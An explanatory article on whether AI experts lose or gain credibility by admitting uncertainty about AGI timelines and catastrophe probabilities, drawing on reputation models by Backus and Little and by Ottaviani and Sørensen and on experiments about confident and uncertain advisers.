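# Whether admitting ignorance about AI's future costs or earns AI developers credibility

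## What it means to admit ignorance about AI's future

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are about when machines will match people at mental work or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is an *AI timeline*. A stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is a *risk number*, which people in the field often call p(doom). Journalists, legislators and investors often ask for both. Some experts give a date or a percentage, some give a wide range, and some say they do not know.

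Nobody has a method that settles either question, so every answer rests on a good deal of ignorance, and speakers differ in how much of it they show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of research from many disciplines, describes two opposed expectations about the effects of admitting uncertainty. Many scientists and policy makers seem to assume that it makes them look incompetent, encourages their critics and lowers trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has proposed that such openness might build trust instead.

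### Timelines and risk numbers

An AI timeline is hard to interpret without knowing what it predicts. Forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, but leading forecasters define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses two definitions. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg's full AGI would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and would follow three to six years after minimal AGI.

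Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, though other outlets give different earlier figures. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity unaided.

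If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027 and full AGI followed after Legg's estimated three to six years, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which is later than Hassabis expects it. A listener who heard only "AGI" and a year would wrongly conclude that Legg's forecast was the earlier one.

Risk numbers have the same problem, because "doom" has no fixed meaning either. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The figures also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks the danger is much smaller than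 that of a nuclear holocaust.

The people who get these questions are roughly laboratory staff, independent researchers and officials. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists witnesses from all three groups for a committee hearing on the afternoon of 13 October. Researchers appeared first, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution. Policy staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and then the director of the government's AI Security Institute with two senior civil servants. Officials can both ask and answer these questions. Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had suggested that the possibility of extinction was a worry. That same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham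 told members of Parliament about a warning that AI could advance beyond human control.

Legislators are only part of the audience. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The warning spread through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* raises the possibility that it would complicate Anthropic's upcoming initial public offering. It therefore reached the researcher's peers, the company's prospective investors, the government and the general public. These groups want different things from a forecast, and there is no reason to expect them all to punish or reward the same answer.

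### Six ways of admitting ignorance

Suppose a legislator asks an AI researcher, "When will AGI arrive?" The researcher could admit ignorance in at least six ways, illustrated below with invented answers.

| Way of admitting ignorance | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|
| Declining to forecast | "I have no date to give you, and no odds either." |
| Verbal hedge | "Around 2035, though it could well be sooner or later." |
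| Numeric range | "Some time between 2029 and 2060." |
| Probability near one half | "There is about a 50% chance that it comes by the end of 2035." |
| Number with a warning that it is imprecise | "2035, but that is a gut feeling with no model behind it." |
| Public revision | "Last year I told this committee 2035. I now think 2040." |

Declining to forecast and giving a range of dates are different acts, though both can be called humble. A researcher who declines to forecast can never be wrong about the date, but gives a legislator no date to plan around. A researcher who gives a range can be wrong, since AGI might come outside it, in 2028 or in 2070. The range would be more useful if the researcher added how likely the date is to fall inside it. Without a probability, the listener has to guess whether the researcher would be mildly surprised or astonished by 2070.

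A speaker who gives a 50% chance that AGI will come by the end of 2035 favours neither side, and the listener cannot tell whether the speaker weighed the evidence and found it balanced or never considered it. The answer is still informative about when AGI will come, because it means the speaker is not sure that it will arrive next year or that it will take until next century.

A verbal hedge and a warning about imprecision also sound alike, but they express different kinds of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish *direct* uncertainty, which concerns the thing itself, from *indirect* uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind the claim. In their example of a criminal trial, direct uncertainty is about how likely the accused is to be guilty, and indirect uncertainty is about whether the forensic expert who testified is competent and had the right data. The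 researcher who says "sooner or later" is expressing direct uncertainty about the date, while the one who says "gut feeling" is expressing indirect uncertainty about the method.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. That warning did not stop Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, from attacking the figure in September as "not grounded on science", which Hinton had more or less said already. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Hinton's reply from an interview in the *Guardian*. He said that he meant the number to convey a serious risk, not to predict anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

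The review by van der Bles and colleagues divides these acts more finely, on a nine-step scale in order of falling precision. The first three steps are a full probability distribution, a summary of one (such as a 95% interval), and a rounded figure or range. Next come words with an agreed numerical meaning, such as "likely", which the UN's climate panel defines as a chance of 66% to 100%; looser qualifying words; a list of possibilities; and a bare remark that one might be wrong. The last two steps are saying nothing about uncertainty and denying it. Public revision has no step of its own because it requires two statements made at different times. Two experiments on "uncertainty" may therefore have tested acts with little in common.

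### Median, mode and calibration

Much confusion about AI timelines comes from reducing a range of possible dates to a single year. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive very late or never, so an honest forecast is usually skewed, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
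|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 6% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

The *mode* is the date the forecaster thinks most likely, here 2029. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, here the end of 2032. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, so here it runs from about the middle of 2028 to 2060. The forecaster could truthfully tell one reporter "most likely 2029", another "as likely as not by the end of 2032", and a third "any time from 2028 to 2060". The reporters might think the forecaster kept changing position, though all three answers describe the same forecast. If 2029 ended without AGI, the forecaster would have no reason to be embarrassed,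 having given that outcome a 70% chance from the beginning.

Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* gives Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast has a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, but the philosopher Toby Ord writes in the essay that most people hear a named year as a deadline.

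*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. Similarly, about eighty of a hundred 80% intervals should contain the true answer. If only fifty do, the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

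Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and the arrival of AGI is one event. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Neither outcome will show whether that estimate was right, because about half of well-calibrated 50% forecasts should fail. Listeners can check the forecaster's record on other questions, if one exists. Otherwise they have little to judge by except who the forecaster is and how they talk.

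### Ignorance, disagreement and the unknowable

"I don't know" can describe several situations. In the simplest, the answer exists but the speaker lacks the evidence. If somebody flips a coin and covers it, the coin has already landed, and lifting the hand would show the result. Similarly, some people know what a laboratory's unreleased model can do today, and the rest could find out by testing it. Van der Bles and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, which concerns things we don't know but could, and distinguish it from uncertainty about things we can't know because they haven't happened yet.

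Part of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive comes from events that experts can't yet know about. The date may depend on a technique that nobody has invented, or on whether governments decide to restrict the supply of chips. Another part comes from gaps in what is known about today's systems. Better measurements of those systems would change many people's timelines but wouldn't fix a date, just as better climate data improve a projection without establishing how much coal people will burn.

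Uncertainty can also come from disagreement among confident experts. Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, has hardly any doubt, and LeCun is confident that the danger is small, so an outsider who respects both has good reason to be unsure. An official who tells the public "we don't know" may therefore mean that each expert is in doubt, or that the experts are sure but contradict each other. Van der Bles and colleagues count expert disagreement as a source of scientific uncertainty, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether audiences respond to it differently than to, say, difficulty of measurement.

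### Credibility and influence

*Credibility* here means how competent and honest an audience judges a source to be. *Influence* means how much the source changes what an audience believes, spreads or does. A source can have either without the other. A reader who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is absurd may still send friends an article that gives that estimate. A legislator may trust a cautious witness most, yet write a bill around the year that a bolder witness named.

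Credibility also depends on who is judging. A photograph in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, shows Hinton addressing a briefing for US senators at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. A week later, Huang told a podcast audience that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Some speakers also worry that the way others speak will hurt their own credibility. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and made a backlash inevitable.

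Competence and honesty also need to be considered separately, because admitting ignorance may make a speaker seem less competent but more honest. The legislator who hears "I have no date to give you" may think that a real expert would have one, and also that a dishonest expert would have made one up. If a pollster then asks only whether the legislator trusts the witness, the loss and the gain may cancel out, making the admission seem to have had no effect. So the scientists who fear looking incompetent and the philosopher who expects openness to build trust could both be right.

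A case from outside AI shows that honesty and competence in reporting uncertainty can be judged differently. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The secret assessments behind it warned that the intelligence was limited, but the public version left those warnings out or failed to make them clear. According to van der Bles and colleagues, this had a dramatic effect on public and official opinion and helped lead to war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons. The official inquiry, the Butler Review, later cleared the dossier of deliberate distortion but called the missing warnings "a serious weakness".

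## Why experts with a reputation to protect avoid saying "I don't know"

Economic theory gives some support to scientists who fear that admitting ignorance makes them look incompetent. An expert may have no answer because they lack skill or because nobody could have answered. A listener who can't tell which has reason to think a little less of the expert. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, worked out when this drives experts to guess and what a listener can do about it. Their 2018 working paper of the same title opens with an anecdote from Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive, about a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers complained that he wasn't certain enough. He said that was because he wasn't certain, and they answered that clients were paying $500,000 a year for somebody who was.

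### Good experts, bad experts and unanswerable questions

Suppose a legislator asks an expert a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035, before making a decision that depends on the answer. In the model, chance has already independently determined the true answer, whether the expert is good or bad, and whether the question is answerable. A good expert learns the answer if the question is answerable and learns nothing otherwise. A bad expert never learns anything.

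A good expert who finds no answer knows that the question was unanswerable. A bad expert also finds no answer, but can't tell whether a better expert would have found one. Most of the paper's results depend on this difference.

Experts know whether they are good, but the legislator knows only the probability that they are. The expert says "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and there is no direct penalty for lying. The legislator then chooses a policy anywhere between the one suited to "yes" and the one suited to "no", and does worse the further that policy is from the one suited to the true answer. Finally, the legislator judges how likely the expert is to be good. The expert wants this estimate to be as high as possible, and may also care, to varying degrees, about whether the policy turns out well.

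Backus and Little vary what the legislator learns before judging the expert. The legislator may learn whether the answer was right, whether the question was answerable, both, or neither.

### A worked example

Let half of experts be good, half of questions be answerable, and "yes" and "no" be equally likely. Suppose also that every expert is honest. Out of 100 consultations, 25 involve a good expert and an answerable question, and these produce an answer. Another 25 involve a good expert and an unanswerable question, and 50 involve a bad expert. Those 75 all end in "I don't know", and in 25 of them the expert is good. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

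P(good | "I don't know") = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

Suppose an expert is equally likely to be good or bad, and a question is equally likely to be answerable or unanswerable. If experts are honest, a good one says "I don't know" only when the question is unanswerable, and a bad one always says it. The chance that the expert is good and the question unanswerable is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the chance that the expert is bad is 1/2. Hearing "I don't know" therefore lowers the chance that the speaker is good from 1/2 to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

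If all experts answered honestly, only good ones would say "yes" or "no", so a legislator who heard either answer would be certain the speaker was good. A bad expert could therefore raise the legislator's estimate of the probability that they are good from 1/3 to 1 by making up an answer. A good expert facing an unanswerable question could do the same, so the problem isn't confined to frauds.

The table shows the reputation that each kind of uninformed expert gets, on average, from admitting ignorance and from guessing. It assumes that the legislator initially believes everyone is honest.

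| What the legislator later learns | Bad expert admits | Bad expert guesses | Good expert without an answer admits | Good expert without an answer guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Whether the answer was right | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

With no check at all, experts who care even slightly about the policy give the answer if they know it and guess rather than admit ignorance if they don't. The legislator expects this, so answering no longer earns anyone credit, and the legislator still puts the chance that the expert is good at 1/2. Only five in eight answers are right, and by the model's measure of policy quality, the expert's advice is worth a quarter as much as honest advice.

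In this example, an expert would still be honest if they cared at least roughly 2.7 times as much about the policy as about their reputation, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Checking whether the answer was right

Backus and Little find that checking experts' answers against what later happens isn't enough by itself to make them admit ignorance. If every expert is honest, nobody gives a wrong answer, so Bayes' rule doesn't settle what the legislator should conclude from one. Backus and Little argue that a wrong answer can only show that the expert didn't know. A bad expert and a good expert with an unanswerable question have the same reasons to guess, so the legislator can't tell from the mistake which of them made it. After a wrong answer, the chance that the expert is good falls to 1/3, the same as after an admission of ignorance.

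A guess therefore never does worse than admitting ignorance, and half the time it does much better. Its average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Experts who care little about the policy still guess, but to be honest they now need to care about it only about 1.3 times as much as their reputation, half the previous level.

That conclusion may seem to rest on too mild a penalty for wrong answers. In the worked example, a harsher penalty would make no difference. Even if a wrong answer cut the chance that the speaker is good to zero, a coin-flip guess would leave that chance at 1/2 on average, while an admission would leave it at only 1/3. But a harsher penalty could matter if 90% of experts were good and only 10% of questions were answerable. An honest "I don't know" would then leave the chance at 89%, and few experts would risk that on a guess that was as likely as not to ruin them. The finding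 that checking answers never suffices thus depends on how harshly audiences may judge mistakes. Backus and Little deliberately limit that harshness because they think harsher judgments wouldn't be credible.

### Checking whether the question was answerable

Now suppose the legislator learns whether anyone could have known the answer, but not whether the expert was right. If no one could have known, the legislator can tell that an expert who gave an answer was bluffing; if the expert said "I don't know", the chance that the expert is good stays at 1/2. But saying "I don't know" to an answerable question shows that the expert is bad.

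A good expert who found nothing knows that the question was unanswerable, so admitting ignorance will look fine and guessing will look terrible. A bad expert can't tell whether the question was answerable, so both options are risky. Admitting ignorance yields 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average, because half the time the question is answerable. Guessing yields 1/2, because any answer to an answerable question looks good to a legislator who can't check whether it was right.

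If every bad expert guessed, though, giving an answer would do less for an expert's reputation, and admitting ignorance would do more. Among experts who care only slightly about the policy, the good ones end up always being honest, while the bad ones guess half the time and admit ignorance the other half. When the legislator then hears "I don't know" and learns that the question was unanswerable, the chance that the expert is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Answers are right three times in four, and the advice is worth half as much as fully honest advice but twice as much as advice when all uninformed experts guess.

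This is why Backus and Little prefer the second check. Checking whether a question was answerable rewards good experts, because only they know whether it was, while checking answers treats all uninformed experts alike. Even the second check doesn't make every expert honest. Experts who hardly care about the policy would all be honest here only if at most a third of questions were answerable, because a bad expert who guessed would then usually get caught.

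The expert's slight interest in the policy also matters, because without it an expert who knows the true answer has no reason to say "yes" rather than "no" unless the answer will be checked. *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (Backus and Little, 2020) shows that the two checks together allow full honesty if the share of answerable questions is low enough. The worked example sits exactly on the boundary, where a bad expert expects 1/4 from either guessing or admitting ignorance. If the probability that "yes" is correct rose from 50% to 60%, the expected return from saying "yes" would be 0.3, and bad experts would start guessing again.

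Checking whether a question was answerable can also backfire by giving bad experts more reason to guess, even though good experts still admit ignorance. Suppose 90% of experts are good, three-quarters of questions are answerable, and experts are expected to be honest. Without the check, a bad expert gains about 0.31 by guessing. With it, the gain rises to about 0.53, because if the expert admits ignorance, the legislator will probably find out that a better expert would have known the answer.

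The check also works only if some questions are too hard for every expert. If good experts could sometimes answer even the hardest questions, a confident answer to one might make an expert look brilliant. Backus and Little also analyze a version where skill and difficulty vary by degrees and the legislator makes both checks. In that version, full honesty requires that between a fifth and a half of all questions be too hard for any expert, depending on how uneven the odds of "yes" and "no" are.

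### Herding, exaggeration and reluctance to revise

Forecasters usually have some relevant information, even when they don't know the answer. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models economic forecasters who combine public information with private evidence. It shows that wanting to look well informed can distort a forecast in either direction.

Their reasoning also applies to dates. Suppose most people expect AGI at the start of 2040, a forecaster's research points to the start of 2030, and both deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is then the start of 2035. Listeners who trust that forecast can infer that the research pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will judge the forecaster's skill by how close the research result was. But the forecaster expects AGI in 2035, and would look more skilled if listeners thought the research had pointed to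 2035. To give that impression, the forecaster announces mid-2037, halfway between 2035 and the general expectation of 2040. This is a kind of herding, although the forecaster isn't copying any other forecaster.

Listeners who know about this temptation will discount precise forecasts. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes an outcome in which the forecaster can credibly convey the direction of the private evidence but not its strength. In the example, listeners would believe "earlier than most people think" but not a particular year. Experts may therefore sometimes be vague because nobody would take a precise forecast at face value.

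A contest has the opposite effect. If all the attention goes to whoever comes closest, a forecaster gains little from being right alongside a crowd, and does better to lean towards the private evidence because fewer rivals will make a similar forecast. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, a forecaster in a large contest would put about 62% of the weight on the private evidence instead of 50%, and would announce late 2033. Marinovic and colleagues find that a forecaster who cares about both reputation and winning is honest only when the two incentives happen to cancel out.

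Whether forecasters herd toward the consensus or exaggerate their differences from it is an empirical question. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters in which bold forecasts tended to overshoot, as the contest theory predicts. They also note that the herding result assumes forecasters know no more about their own talent than their audience does. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because talented people's forecasts stray further from the consensus. *The Economist* once reported that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well, and Marinovic and colleagues suggest that having no forecasting reputation to protect helped them.

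Reputation also affects how people respond to new evidence. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, analyse a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to seem a fast learner. The manager at first exaggerates private information, and later becomes unwilling to change course when new information arrives. An AI researcher in the same position would name a striking date early and then defend it for too long instead of revising it publicly.

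However, silence doesn't always hurt an expert's reputation. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who chooses whether and when to predict an event. Real experts may learn the outcome at some point, and if they do, they report it at once. Quacks never learn anything but predict anyway, hoping to be right by luck. Because quacks predict more often than experts do, any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, while the reputation of an analyst who stays silent slowly improves.

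Quacks accept this temporary loss only if being proved right brings an outsized reward, as in markets where a few stars get most of the money. Public debate about AI may be such a market, since a few famous forecasters get much of the attention. If so, people who make predictions about AGI should face some suspicion until their predictions are tested, and those who keep quiet should benefit from it. A researcher who openly refuses to give a legislator a date is in a different position, though, because the analyst in this model can keep quiet without refusing a request.

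*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, partly supports the reputational theory. Reporters in the study wanted to seem well informed, and evaluators compared their reports with what happened. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The experiment also produced two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict. It tests the herding model more closely than it tests Backus and Little's. Most of the evidence on whether listeners punish an unsure adviser comes from experiments in which advisers compete for clients.

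### How far the models fit AI timelines

Ottaviani and Sørensen limit their basic model to outcomes that forecasts can't affect, that somebody can meaningfully forecast, and that everyone later observes. AI timelines fit these conditions badly. For example, a forecast that AGI is three years away could change when it arrives, because a legislator who believes the forecast may vote to restrict chips and an investor who believes it may pay for more of them.

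The outcome may also come too late to matter. People will soon be able to check Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, but a researcher who names 2055 may have retired by then. Even when the date arrives, people may disagree about whether a forecast was right, because a system could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI and still fail Hassabis's test. Forecasters who used different definitions could then all claim to have been right.

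Until people agree on what happened, the audience for a long-range forecast is close to the one in the first row of the table, where guessing benefits the forecaster most. Risk estimates are even harder to check. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to credit the forecasters, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 10% won't have been proved wrong.

The second check looks more promising because it doesn't require waiting for AGI. Backus and Little suggest that it could be done through peer review, in which other experts judge whether a question is feasible without trying to answer it. A parliamentary committee could ask a panel of AI researchers whether any evidence available today could settle the date of AGI to within five years. If the panel agreed that none could, a witness who declined to give a date would look careful, and one who named a single year with great confidence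 would need to justify the claim.

The reviewers on the panel would probably disagree about whether the question was answerable. Hinton and LeCun both regard probabilities of catastrophe as wild guesses, while Kokotajlo gives detailed probabilities for when AI will match top experts. Reviewers also have reputations to protect, and one who has published a date has an obvious interest in saying that the question is answerable. In the model, the legislator learns for certain whether it was answerable, but a split panel would leave the legislator unsure and give less protection to a witness who said "I don't know".

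The model also assumes that good experts can recognise an unanswerable question. That assumption is doubtful for forecasts of AGI, whose arrival date may depend on techniques nobody has invented. The question can also be partly answerable, since a researcher might have strong evidence that AGI won't arrive next year but almost none for choosing between 2035 and 2045.

How much an admission of ignorance hurts an expert's reputation still depends heavily on whether the audience thinks the question is answerable. If experts are honest and half of them are good, hearing "I don't know" cuts a legislator's estimate of the chance that the speaker is good from 50% to 9% if the legislator thinks nine in ten such questions are answerable, but only to 47% if the legislator thinks one in ten is. A witness who explains convincingly why nobody can know the date should therefore lose less credibility than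 one who gives no explanation. But a bad expert can learn to give the same explanation, so in the model only an independent check can distinguish good experts from bad ones.

### What the models leave out

In Backus and Little's model, experts either know the answer for certain or know nothing, and they can't give a range or a probability. Backus and Little say they chose this coarser setting because it was easier to analyse. Of the six ways of admitting ignorance, only declining to forecast has a close counterpart in the model. The results don't show whether a researcher who gives a range would lose as much credibility as one who declines to forecast.

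The audience in these models judges experts only on competence. Backus and Little's experts don't inherently want to tell the truth, and the legislator gives them no credit for candour itself, so the model excludes O'Neill's suggestion by assumption. Admitting ignorance can still raise an expert's reputation in the model, as it did after the answerability check, but only by making the expert look more competent.

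These listeners also reason far better than most people. They know what share of experts is good, apply Bayes' rule correctly and account for everyone's incentives. A real legislator may simply take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and may never check later who was right.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also leave out forecasters whose income depends on what their listeners do next, and these include some of the most prominent AI forecasters. The head of an AI company, for example, may gain if investors believe that AGI is close, regardless of how the forecast affects their own reputation.

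Backus and Little point out that academics are often very cautious in what they claim, even though they care a great deal about their reputations. Their model suggests this may be because academics answer to peers who can tell which questions are still open. AI researchers speak to such peers at conferences, but they also speak to legislators, reporters and investors, most of whom can't. The same researcher might have good reason to say "I don't know" to peers but predict a specific year when speaking to the others.

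## Experiments on confident and unsure advisers

Listeners who can't check an answer often take the speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. It works well enough when people who know more also sound surer, but a speaker can exploit it by sounding surer than they are.

### Evidence that confidence sells

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave probabilities that were too extreme. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisers judged 24 fictional stocks and were right about the same number of them.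 Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

As an invented example, suppose each adviser was right about 16 of the 24 stocks, but the moderate adviser was 67% sure each time and the extreme adviser was 95% sure. The moderate adviser's confidence would match the results almost exactly, while the extreme adviser would need to have been right about 23 times to justify being 95% sure. A student who counted only correct calls would have no reason to prefer either adviser, and one who compared confidence with accuracy would choose the moderate adviser. But Price and Stone found that confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

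The study compared an adviser who gave moderate probabilities with one who gave extreme probabilities. Because both gave probabilities, it didn't compare admitting uncertainty with denying it. The closest parallel in AI is two people with the same information, one of whom puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other at 95%.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisers try to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser was paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

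A press account of Moore's work, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes a game in which people bought advice to help them guess weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before paying, but not the weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse one adviser's advice.

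### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested two kinds of uncertainty separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. An adviser can cast doubt on a definite forecast, as in "I'm not sure, but the Cubs will win," or give an uncertain forecast without sounding unsure, as in "the Cubs have a 57% chance."

In the first six studies, workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, and earned more if they were right. For each game they received advice supposedly from a different person. The advice was always good, because Gaertig and Simmons took it from well-calibrated betting markets. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago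 Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who makes population projections, quotes many of the detailed results.

| How the adviser put it | Ratings compared with a plain forecast |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but" before the forecast | Lower |
| The team will "probably" win | Lower |
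| A range of total points, such as 197 to 217 | No lower |
| The team is "more likely" to win | No lower |
| "I am 57% confident" that the team will win | The same |
| A 57% chance, or "about" a 57% chance | Higher |
| "I am very confident that" before the forecast | Higher |

The result for "probably" is hard to explain, because the word expresses doubt about the game rather than the adviser and means much the same as "more likely", which didn't hurt advisers' credibility. One guess is that listeners heard "probably" as a sign that the adviser hadn't bothered to work out the odds.

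When participants made their own predictions, they were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In the last two studies, they chose between an adviser who gave a plain forecast and one who gave approximate odds. The adviser who gave odds was preferred by 82.4% of participants, and by 83.8% when the two advisers swapped roles.

This result is compatible with Price and Stone's, because people can prefer odds to a flat prediction and still like some odds better than others. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated probabilities such as 73% or 85% more highly than those close to 50%, which are less help in choosing a winner. An adviser who raises a 67% estimate to 95% could therefore still gain from it.

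### Whether ranges change what people do

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) looked more closely at influence in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants and bonuses for accuracy. Participants made their own forecast, saw an adviser's best guess, and in most of the studies chose which of the two to submit. At least half of them also saw a range around the guess. For example, a statistical model's forecast for an American football game might be 45 total points, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

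In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow advice that came with a range. The difference was statistically significant in seven studies but usually small. Across the sports studies, people chose the adviser's forecast about three percentage points more often when it came with a range. In a study about the preferences of other survey respondents, they chose it 34.8% of the time without a range and about 41% of the time with one, whether the range was a 75% or a 95% interval.

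In July 2020, participants in one study predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August, then revised their answers after seeing a real epidemiological model's forecast. On average, they moved 48% of the way towards the forecast when it was given without a range and 52% when it came with a 95% interval.

Giving a range can increase a bad forecaster's influence as well as a good one's, so these gains don't show that listeners were rewarding honesty. In one baseball study, the human adviser's forecasts were random numbers between 13 and 26, and participants did better by trusting themselves. They still chose the adviser more often when the forecasts came with a range (35.4% of choices, compared with 31.1% without one). Another study compared good advice with random advice and found no sign that the effect of a range depended on the quality of the advice.

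Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why a range might persuade. Listeners may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen. They can also use a range to check whether their own guess is reasonable, and may revise a guess that falls outside it. A range could persuade for this second reason even if it did not make the adviser more credible. A legislator who had assumed that AGI was a century away might reconsider on hearing "between 2029 and 2060", without trusting the witness any more than before.

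Many advisers avoid giving ranges, which is odd if ranges don't hurt an adviser's credibility. Part of the reason is overconfidence, but Gaertig and Simmons also cite Van Zant (2022) as evidence that advisers overstate their confidence partly to make a good impression. Advisers may be wrong about what impresses people. They may also be thinking of situations in which they have rivals, where Radzevick and Moore's results suggest that sounding confident helps.

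### Listeners who distrust confidence

Average results can hide opposite reactions among listeners. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert, unless the context suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sport, both when people judged one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters.

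Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Forecasters could seem more expert even if they were less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied more. By that logic, an AI researcher who is nearly certain that AGI won't arrive next year but openly unsure whether it will come in 2035 or 2045 should look more expert than one who is equally confident in every prediction.

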